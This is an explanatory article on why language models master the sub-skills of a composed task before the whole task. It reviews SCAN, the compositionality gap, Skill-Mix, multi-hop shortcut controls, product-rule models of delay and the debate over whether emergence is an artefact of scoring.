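# Why language models can learn the parts of a composed task before they show the whole

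## What a composed task is and how composition is tested

A composed task is one that a language model can solve only by applying several simpler abilities and joining them correctly. During training, language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text, often acquire the simpler abilities first and succeed at the composed task later, sometimes much later. Researchers use several kinds of test to detect and measure this delay, and the tests differ a good deal in what a high or low score proves.

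A language model that can turn "write" into "writing" and can put a word in capitals may still fail when asked to do both at once, returning "writing" or "WRITE" instead of "WRITING". Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, built 38 composed tasks of this kind by chaining operations from a set of 53 simple ones, so they knew exactly which operations each task combined. These simple operations are the sub-skills of the composed task. The term describes how the researchers built the test, and they do not claim that a network computes capitalisation as a single unit.

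Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, as the model processes billions or trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. An experimenter can give the three requests above to every checkpoint and plot three learning curves, one for each sub-skill and one for the composed task, to see which rose first.

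The accuracy curves depend on how answers are scored. Liu and colleagues use exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer only if all of it is right, so "WRITINg" scores zero, the same as a blank. Under this scoring, accuracy on a composed task may stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. Researchers call such a rise emergence, and they dispute how much of the steepness comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues date the rise by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold, such as 80 per cent. They also tried a threshold relative to each model's own best score. If that threshold is half the best score, even a model that peaks at 10 per cent counts as having acquired the task when it passes 5 per cent.

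A model may also write down "writing" first and then capitalise it. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. With the middle result on the page, the model does two simple tasks instead of one composed task, so scores with and without a chain of thought measure different abilities.

### Late in training and late in size

A capability can appear late in training, when a single model fails at its early checkpoints and succeeds at its later ones. It can also appear only in larger models, when small models fail even after their training is complete. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence by model size. In one of its examples, GPT-3 models score close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reach 13 billion parameters, when accuracy jumps. Each point on that graph is a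 different finished model, whereas each point on a curve in Liu and colleagues' graphs is a moment in the training of one model.

Results from varying model size do not carry over to varying training time, or the reverse. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve below a minimum number of layers. A network even one layer short will fail at every checkpoint, however long it trains. Because a network with enough layers can also fail early in training and succeed later, a single failed test does not show whether the network needs more layers or more training. The critical size for a task can also change, since, as Wei and colleagues point out, better training data can bring an ability within reach of a smaller model.

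### Combinations held out of training

An experimenter who controls the training data can leave out certain combinations, keep all their parts in, and then test the model on the combinations it hasn't seen. Success on these is called compositional generalisation. The best-known benchmark for it is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* to settle the thirty-year-old question of whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned as people do. A person who learns a new verb, for example, can immediately use it with "twice" or "and".

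In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. "Jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. A small grammar with 13 input words and six output actions generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, a common choice for machine translation at the time, on these commands alone. They tried 180 configurations, mostly with five runs each, and split the commands between training and testing in several ways.

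| What the test commands required | What the training data lacked | Best accuracy in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | Nothing systematic | 99.8% |
| Outputs of 24 to 48 actions | Any output longer than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combined uses of "turn left" | Every combined use of "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combined uses of "jump" | Every combined use of "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did very well on the random division with little training data. When trained on 2 per cent of the commands, they got about 54 per cent of the others right, and when trained on 4 per cent, about 93 per cent. But the test commands in this division are new only as wholes. The network has seen their halves many times in other commands, so it can succeed by swapping familiar pieces.

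SCAN is best known for its "jump" division. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, repeated until it made up a tenth of all presentations, while "run", "walk" and "look" appeared in all sorts of combinations. The network could translate "jump" and "run twice" but not "jump twice". The contrast with "turn left" suggests why. The action LTURN also occurs in the translation of "walk left" and many other commands, so the network sees it among other actions even when the words "turn left" never appear in a combination. JUMP occurs in training only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni found that the network's internal representation of "run" was close to that of "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means identical direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as a verb like the others, so what it had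 learned about "twice" did not extend to "jump".

The network could learn to combine the new verb, but it needed dozens of demonstrations. When Lake and Baroni added 8 different combined uses of "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3 per cent. It reached 77.8 per cent with 16 uses and 88.4 per cent with 32. They suspect that a person would need no such demonstrations.

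Because experimenters know every line of SCAN's training data, they can tell that a right answer to "jump twice" did not come from memory. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. In the division by length, for example, training is limited to commands that take at most 22 actions. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) observes that a phrase such as "walk around left thrice" already takes 24, so the limit removes this pattern from training, and about 80 per cent of the test commands contain it. A network may therefore fail because it cannot produce long outputs or because the pattern was missing from its training. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, suggests that the random division may test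 only a weak form of systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts and rules.

Researchers designed later benchmarks to make the held-out combinations more representative. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, list several, including COGS, in which the model must give the formal meaning of English sentences; gSCAN, which places the commands in a grid world; and PCFG SET, which uses an artificial language of string operations. They also describe a general way to divide data, which keeps the individual parts about equally frequent in training and testing but makes the combinations as different as possible. Divisions made this way are harder. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA, a method that improves generalisation by recombining fragments of the training data, gets 82 per cent on the "jump" division and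 less than 52 per cent on these. Most such benchmarks use synthetic data, and Sinha and colleagues doubt that they capture the variety of real problems.

Nearly a decade on, whether a neural network can do SCAN depends on the network. Small standard transformers trained from scratch still fail the "jump" test. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports zero accuracy for two-layer models throughout training, under all four training schedules tested. MIRAGE, a specialised system presented in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), can pass. It reaches 99.6 per cent after training on randomly generated grammars, with access to a library of SCAN's patterns during the test.

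Large language models nearly solved the SCAN benchmark in 2022 by writing out steps. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a model 8 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to translate short commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) works through an example in which "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates these in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt. This method scored 99.7 per cent on the length division, against 8.2 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-3, according to a comparison in *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022). That score can't be used to settle Lake and Baroni's question, because the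 prompt demonstrates how to combine the parts, and because SCAN has been public online since 2017, so later training corpora may include it.

### The compositionality gap

Outside researchers cannot hold combinations out of a commercial language model's training data, and they usually cannot inspect that data. They can still compare how well a model does on the parts of a task with how well it does on the whole. Ofir Press and colleagues did this in 2022 for the GPT-3 family, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and named the result the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the measure and applies it to newer models.

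The measure uses two-hop questions, which chain two facts. To give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, a model needs the director (Martin Scorsese) and his birth year (1942). Scorsese is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. The experimenter separately asks the model who directed the film, when Scorsese was born, and the two-hop question itself. The gap is the share of two-hop questions the model answers wrongly, among those for which it gets both single facts right.

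Suppose a model is tested on 100 two-hop questions and on the two single facts behind each one. It gets both facts right for 60 of the questions, and it answers 36 of those 60 correctly and 24 wrongly. For the other 40, it gets at least one fact wrong but still answers 4 of the questions correctly.

Compositionality gap = 24 / 60 = 40%

The plain accuracy on the two-hop questions is also 40 per cent (36 + 4 out of 100), but that is a coincidence, as a second invented model shows. This model has learned more facts and gets both parts right for 90 questions. It answers 54 of those 90 correctly and none of the other 10, so its accuracy is higher, at 54 per cent, but its gap is still 40 per cent (36 / 90). Accuracy alone would not show that all the improvement came from knowing more facts and that the second model is no better than the first at joining them.

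In the first example, the model answered 4 of the 40 questions correctly while lacking at least one of the facts that lead to the answer, so it must have guessed or reached the answer another way. It may have done the same for some of the 36 successes, in which case the true gap is larger than 40 per cent. Comparing two models is also difficult, because each model's gap is measured on the questions for which that model has both facts, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. A fair comparison uses only questions for which both models have both facts.

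Models much newer than GPT-3 still show the gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on four tasks, giving them ten worked examples and a new item in each prompt. The gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model tested to 39 per cent in the largest, but did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Among commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, it was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini. The o4-mini figure comes from an easier test, because that model could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

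### Skill-Mix and the counting argument

Two-hop questions join two facts in a fixed order, but many tasks in ordinary language require several skills at the same time and in no particular order. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this using 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 unusual topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and one topic at random and asks for a short text that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The model therefore cannot give each skill its own sentence and has to combine some of them. It receives a definition and an example of every skill, so it is unlikely to fail because it doesn't know what the words mean.

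A second language model then grades the text. It gives one point for each of the k skills, one for staying on topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the length, so full marks are k + 3. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B as graders and checked samples by hand. LLaMA-2 graded more generously, especially on texts from models in its own family. Human grading was not clearly better, because the marks of five language researchers differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks. The test's designers needed over seven minutes per item to write their own answers for k = 4.

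Skill-Mix reduces the chance of memorisation by drawing on a very large number of skill combinations. With N skills there are N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose k of them. For 101 skills this gives 5,050 pairs but about 79 million sets of five, and each set can be combined with any of 100 topics. A corpus with thousands of examples of every pair may still contain no examples of most sets of five.

Yu and colleagues estimated how often skills and topics occur in RedPajama, a public training corpus, after removing the 17 most common skills, which left 84. Let p be the average frequency of a skill, q the average frequency of a topic and L the number of sentences in the corpus. If skills and topics occur independently, a given set of k skills should occur with a given topic about pᵏ × q × L times. Their upper estimates are p = 0.0144, q = 0.0022 and L = 50 billion, so each additional skill divides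 the expected count by about 70.

| k | Combinations of skills and topic | Expected occurrences of each in the corpus | GPT-4, share of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 349 thousand | about 22,800 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 9.5 million | about 330 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 193 million | about 5 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 3.1 billion | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 41 billion | 0.001 | 0.08 |

Yu and colleagues give the expected occurrences for k = 5 and k = 6; the other rows follow from the same formula. The GPT-4 column shows the best of three attempts under their strictest grading, in which a skill earns no point if the text mentions it by name.

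The expected count drops below one when the number of skills rises from four to five. At k = 5, the corpus can contain at most 7 in every 100 combinations, while GPT-4 earned full marks on 12. Even if all 7 were among those 12, the other 5 would be new, which is more than a third of its successes. By the same reasoning, nearly all of its successes at k = 6 are new. Yu and colleagues could not show this for any other model of the time. Under the same strict grading, LLaMA-2-70B scored 0.22 for two skills and zero for three.

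The argument has two weaknesses. Skills in real text do not occur independently, since a writer of persuasive prose uses several rhetorical devices together, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. GPT-4's training data is also secret and may be larger than RedPajama. Either problem could matter at k = 5, where the margin is thin, but the margin at k = 6 is wide. Every pair of skills within a new set of six has probably occurred thousands of times, so only the combination of many familiar pairs within five sentences is new.

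The scores in the table are from 2023, and how the frontier models of 2026 would score is an open question. GPT-4 already scored 0.95 at k = 2, which suggests that small values of k would no longer distinguish between newer models. Yu and colleagues expected this and designed the test so that evaluators can raise k or use rarer skills and topics.

### Right answers without composition

No such counting argument is available for two-hop questions, because each has one short answer that a model may reach without combining two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) examined these shortcuts and built a test that rules out most of them. Their running example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that answers it properly combines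 the fact that Johansson was born in 1984 with the fact that the United States hosted the Games that year.

A model can give the right answer without joining the facts internally. It may have learned a direct association between the first item and the answer. Johansson is American, and her name appears with "United States" in many documents, so the model can answer correctly without using the year 1984. It may also guess from frequency, because "The Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of" is often followed by "United States", whoever the question is about. Or a training document may already state the combined fact, and the model recalls it whole. Finally, the model may write "1984" before it answers. This is real composition by chain of thought, but it does not show whether the network can join the facts internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

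Yang and colleagues guarded against each of these problems. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and kept only questions whose first item and answer never occur in the same document. This removes direct associations and most documents that could state the combined fact. They also dropped questions in which the name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" reveals its country. To catch guesses, they gave the model incomplete versions of each question, with "the person" in place of Johansson's name or with the birth clause missing. If the model still answered correctly, they discarded the question for that model. To prevent written steps, they posed the task as filling in a blank, instructed the model not to reason aloud, and discarded any response that mentioned the bridge entity before the answer or listed several candidates.

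The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 test cases. Yang and colleagues ran 41 models on it. After removing the suspect cases, they took the two-hop questions for which a model got both single facts right and scored the model by the share of these it answered correctly. This score is 100 per cent minus the compositionality gap. For comparison, they also scored models on a similar set of questions without any of the safeguards. Averaged over models, the safeguards cut the score to about a third.

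The same analysis casts doubt on the original measurements of the gap. In 85 per cent of the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used, the first item and the answer occur together in Dolma, a single public corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure is 100 per cent. Co-occurrence does not prove that GPT-3 took the shortcut, but some of its correct answers may not be compositions, so the measured gap on those questions is, if anything, too small.

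With the safeguards in place, and counting only two-hop questions for which it had both facts, GPT-4o answered 7.6 per cent correctly without written steps and 92.8 per cent with them. There were almost no questions that it could answer only without written steps. So the model had the sub-skills and could combine them in writing, but it mostly could not combine them internally.

The 7.6 per cent is an average over very unequal groups. GPT-4o scored 84.5 per cent when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7 per cent when it was a year, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 6.7. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 cases, or 96 per cent, and a country in only 166. The filter caused this imbalance because people and universities so often appear in the same document as facts about their countries that few such questions pass it. With equal numbers of each kind, the same models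 would have had an overall score several times higher. Yang and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report results separately for each type of question. The scores date from 2024, and the models are now several generations old.

A search of public corpora can only approximate what a commercial model saw in training, although Yang and colleagues found that strong results on particular question types persisted when they extended the check to the whole web through Google. OLMo 7B, an open model, doesn't require this approximation because its developers have published the training data in order, along with the checkpoints. Yang and colleagues examined 557 of these checkpoints. In 110 cases, the model got each of the two facts right at some point and did not appear to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at any point in only 13 of those cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had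 learned the single facts first.

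## Why success on the whole can lag behind success on the parts

A model completes a composed task only if every part of it succeeds. Its chance of completing the task is therefore the chance that the first part succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. For a task with three parts:

P(whole) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

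If the parts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the chance of completing a task with n parts is pⁿ. With five parts, that chance is about 0.03 when p is 0.5, 0.59 when p is 0.9, and 0.95 when p is 0.99.

As a model gets steadily better at the parts, its score on the whole task barely moves at first. If its success rate on each of five parts is 0.5, one more percentage point on each part adds only about 0.3 points to the whole. At 0.99, one more point on each adds nearly 5. A graph of the whole-task score therefore has a long flat stretch followed by a climb, even though no part improved suddenly.

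Using the same pass mark for parts and wholes also produces a delay. Suppose a sub-skill or a composed task counts as acquired at 80 per cent accuracy. A model that has just reached 80 per cent on each of five independent sub-skills will complete only 33 per cent of the tasks that need all five. It needs almost 96 per cent on each part to reach 80 per cent on the whole, so it will pass the whole later than the parts, even if it joins the parts perfectly.

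In practice the parts are rarely independent. Suppose a task has five parts, and the model succeeds at each part on 90 per cent of test items. If all the failures fall on the same difficult items, the model completes the whole task 90 per cent of the time. If no two failures fall on the same item, it completes the task only 50 per cent of the time. Independent failures would give 59 per cent. Testing the parts separately shows only that the success rate on the whole task is between 50 and 90 per cent.

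The formula covers only the parts that the experimenter has listed. If a model can fail at joining the parts, the product needs another factor for that step. GPT-4o, for example, failed most two-hop questions without written steps even when it knew both facts, so the parts alone cannot explain those failures. The formula also assumes that one failure is final, but in long chains a model can sometimes correct an earlier mistake.

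### An experiment with shapes, colours and sizes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used the product rule to explain a delay that they could follow from start to finish. Their diffusion models produce images instead of text, starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a label. Each image is 28 pixels square and shows one circle or triangle, which is red or blue and large or small, making eight possible combinations. The label gives the three attributes as binary digits, so a failure can't come from misreading a sentence.

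In the main experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained the model on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three figures that differ from it in one attribute (a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle). They sorted the four held-out combinations by concept distance, the number of attributes in which a combination differs from the nearest one in the training data. The small red triangle, the large blue triangle and the small blue circle have distance 1, and the small blue triangle has distance 2.

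After every epoch, or full pass through the training data, the researchers generated 50 images for each combination and used three automatic classifiers to judge shape, colour and size. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by about the fourth epoch, but most figures came out red until about the tenth. It began to produce blue figures at distance 1 around epoch 20. It produced small blue triangles only around epoch 40, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly. With a fourth attribute, a black or white background, the model learned combinations in the same order, up to distance 3.

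The researchers also varied the number of images of a single combination in the training data, from none to 300. About 10 large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour. Large red triangles had little effect until their number passed a critical threshold, after which the model learned to change shape. Held-out combinations needed more examples than trained ones. Okawa and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may be able to keep a capability out of a model without removing every relevant image from its training data. This suggestion extrapolates far beyond experiments on geometric figures, and even there the threshold differed between colour and shape.

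A different choice of four training combinations caused a failure that more training did not fix. The only small figure in the data was a triangle. The model associated smallness with triangles, and when the label specified a small circle, red or blue, it produced a small triangle. Fine-tuning (further training on added examples) with large blue triangles did not help, and fine-tuning with the missing small circles made the model forget other combinations it had learned. The researchers also tried four mirrored versions of their training sets. Two of them led to the same failure, including a mirror image of the set that had worked in the main experiment.

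To test whether the results extend to real images, Okawa and colleagues trained on 15,000 photographs of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The attributes were gender, smiling and hair colour. Accuracy again rose at distance 1 before distance 2, but accuracy on one held-out combination at distance 1 rose before accuracy on the combinations in the training data, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the dataset. Not every combination reached full accuracy. The researchers attribute this to limited training time, but the classifiers used to score the images also made errors. They were right 96, 86 and 95 per cent of the time on gender, expression and hair colour. If their errors were independent, even flawless images would score only about 78 per cent for all three attributes together.

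### A simple model of the delay

Okawa and colleagues then reduced the argument to a formula. Suppose a task needs n abilities. At each training step, the model learns each ability it still lacks with probability p, independently of the others, and it never forgets one. The chance that it still lacks a given ability after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so the chance that it has learned it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. The chance that it has learned all n is

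P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

To find when P reaches some threshold P*, take the nth root of both sides, which gives 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ = P*^(1/n), and solve for t:

t = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, the number of steps is approximately:

| Abilities needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

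At step 69, the model has a 50 per cent chance of having learned any given ability, but only about a one in a thousand chance of having learned all ten. Its chance of having learned all ten reaches 50 per cent at step 269, when its chance for each single ability is 93 per cent. The number of steps needed to reach a 50 per cent chance of having learned every ability grows slowly as abilities are added. Going from 10 to 100 abilities adds about 226 steps, and going from 100 to 1,000 would add about 229 more.

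Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when a task combines more abilities. Under the formula, this is true only relative to the time already spent. Going from a 10 per cent to a 90 per cent chance of success takes 219 steps for one ability, 296 for ten and 306 for a hundred, so the climb actually becomes slightly slower. It looks sudden because the chance of success stayed low for so long beforehand. A logarithmic axis, the usual choice for graphs of model size, strengthens this impression because the climb for a hundred abilities, from step 376 to step 682, takes up much less of the axis than the climb for one, from step 10 to step 229.

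The formula also uses the same p for every ability, but one slow ability can delay the whole task more than many equally difficult ones do. If nine of the ten abilities have a p of 0.01 and the tenth has a p of 0.001, the chance of having all ten reaches 50% at about step 700 instead of step 269. By then, the model has almost certainly had the other nine for a long time.

### The product and the slowest part

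In the image experiment, the multiplication comes partly from the scoring method. Okawa and colleagues define accuracy on a combination as the product of the probabilities that three classifiers assign to the correct shape, colour and size. A second definition, in their appendix, counts an image as correct only if all three classifiers identify the right attribute. Under either definition, one bad attribute makes the score low, regardless of how the network works internally.

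How much this matters is clear from a comparison with a simple average. Suppose two attributes score 0.9 and the third improves.

| Third score | Average of the three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The average rises by less than half, while the product becomes nine times as large. Okawa and colleagues plotted both scores for the small blue triangle, and only the product rose suddenly. They call the average deceptive, which is reasonable for this task because a small red triangle doesn't meet a request for a small blue one. But if the product is the right score because the task requires all three attributes, then the multiplication follows from the task and isn't a finding about how the network learns.

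Okawa and colleagues' graphs of the separate attributes show that colour was the last to become accurate on small blue triangles. Once shape and size are nearly always right, the product of the three scores is nearly equal to the colour score, so a rule under which the whole is only as good as its worst part would fit the curve about as well as the product rule. The two rules give clearly different results when several parts are mediocre. If all three scores are 0.7, the whole would score 0.34 under the product rule and 0.7 under the worst-part rule. Explaining the lag on the small blue triangle therefore mostly means explaining why colour came so late. Okawa and colleagues point out that red was the majority colour in training. However, triangles and small figures, like blue ones, each appeared in only one of the four training combinations, so rarity alone doesn't explain the delay if the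 combinations were equally common. The slowest attribute also differed between combinations, and for the small red triangle it was shape.

The colour results also conflict with the formula's assumption that an ability, once learned, works in every combination. In the experiment, the model could make distance-1 figures blue at about epoch 20, but it could make the small triangle, the farthest figure, blue only at about epoch 40. A test of colour on the nearer figures would have shown the skill about 20 epochs before it worked on the small triangle. Success on the whole task depends on the chance of getting the colour right given that the figure is a small triangle, and this can stay low long after the model has learned to produce blue elsewhere.

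Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that multiplication partly explains sudden abilities in larger networks, but they warn against applying their results directly to such networks. Their experiment shows that a model can learn combinations it never saw, in order of their distance from the training data and well after mastering the combinations it did see.

### Whether the metric creates emergence

The product rule is also central to a dispute about large language models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the sudden gains reported for larger models come from how researchers score the answers. Cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct next token, typically falls smoothly as models grow. A loss of 0.69 on a digit means the model gives the right digit a probability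 of 0.5. Exact match requires all L digits of an answer to be right, so accuracy is roughly that probability to the power L. The expected number of wrong digits, by contrast, is L times the error rate per digit, so it falls in proportion to that rate.

In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, the answer has five digits, and errors on different digits are independent.

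| Relative model size | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at exact match sees two models that can't add and then a rapid improvement, but the number of wrong digits falls from the start. The size of the test also matters, because the smallest model gets about 3 answers in 10,000 right and will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

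Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance (how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer), performance improved smoothly. A much larger set of questions showed that even the small models scored above chance on exact match. The researchers acknowledge that errors on neighbouring digits are not independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

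They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92 per cent of the abilities on a hand-made list appeared when models were scored by either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the model's most probable option is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence themselves by changing the score. Small image classifiers improved smoothly with size on single handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for several correct characters in a row.

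The product rule does not explain multiple-choice grades, because the model gives only one answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the mechanism as a threshold on a continuous score. If the score rises gradually with model size but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a fixed value, the recorded result can jump from 0 to 1 even though the score itself does not jump. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares this to an athlete who jumps a little higher each week and one day starts to clear a one-metre hurdle.

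Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. The emergence score they used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps has itself drawn criticism. It divides the total change in performance by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

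Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper that defined emergence by model size, accepts much of the evidence but disputes its importance. In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he argues that anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He grants that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but says partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not measure the ability to add. In earlier work, Wei and colleagues had already found hidden progress of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. On BIG-Bench tasks where small models scored near chance, the loss was still improving.

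The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. An accountant who needs a correct total can't use one with a wrong digit, so for the accountant the ability does arrive late and fairly quickly. A researcher who wants to know whether the network changed abruptly should look at accuracy on the individual digits, which improves gradually. Windows on Theory adds that many real tasks, especially those with long reasoning, require every step to succeed, and that researchers often can't divide such a task into simpler steps until they have solved it. Arithmetic answers already divide into digits, but other tasks may have no list of parts to score. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li makes the related objection that the Stanford team did not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.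 Whether continuous scores help to forecast success is a separate question, which Wei also considered open.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

Scoring does not seem to cause every jump, because some appear even with a continuous score such as loss. Wei mentions one task, transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet, in which the loss has a large kink as models grow. The most detailed evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese data, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Instead of comparing performance with model size, they compared it with pre-training loss, the model's average loss on its training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about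 equally well.

On eight of the twelve sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were two sets of school and professional exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and a set of math word problems in an English and a Chinese version. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

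Schaeffer and colleagues found that emergence in LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared when they measured performance with the Brier score, where lower is better. Du and colleagues argue that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete certainty is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25 per cent is also guessing, but scores 0.75. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore look like smooth progress on the task when the model has only become less confident. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the tasks Schaeffer and colleagues used, which would mean the threshold was real. The loss on the correct answer has a similar weakness, because a model can assign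 higher probability to all the options, including the wrong ones.

Du and colleagues found more of a bend in the curve than a leap, since accuracy rises gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The 2.2 threshold depends on their training text and how they divided it into tokens. They did not apply continuous scores to the word problems, which are the clearest example of a composed task among the four.

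Their result is evidence against the claim that scoring creates every threshold, but not against the product rule, because a continuous score on the final answer still reflects the multiplication of the step probabilities. Suppose an exam question takes three unwritten steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and the model guesses among four options if any step fails. The average probability it gives to the correct option is then 0.25 + 0.75p³. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, this average rises from 0.27 to 0.41 to 0.80. It stays near the guessing level at first and then climbs, even though the score is continuous and p rises in equal increments. Nobody has shown that MMLU questions work this way. The example shows only that a threshold in the final probability is compatible with gradual improvement in unmeasured parts.

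Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another source of jumps by repeating the same training many times. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. For each model size they used hundreds of random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. To rule out an effect of exact match, the researchers also measured the largest loss on any single digit of the answer, which is continuous, and the two groups remained.

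Most graphs of performance against size show only one trained model at each size, so they can jump if one model falls into the lower group and the next larger one into the upper group. Across all seeds, the share of successful models rose gradually with size once the network had a minimum capacity, in this case three layers or two attention heads per layer. The models on either side of a jump can therefore really differ in whether they have the ability, but the size at which the jump appears is partly luck.

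Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued its training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent of MMLU questions in the mixture, most models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or above, and their losses split too. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run on the 10 per cent mixture.

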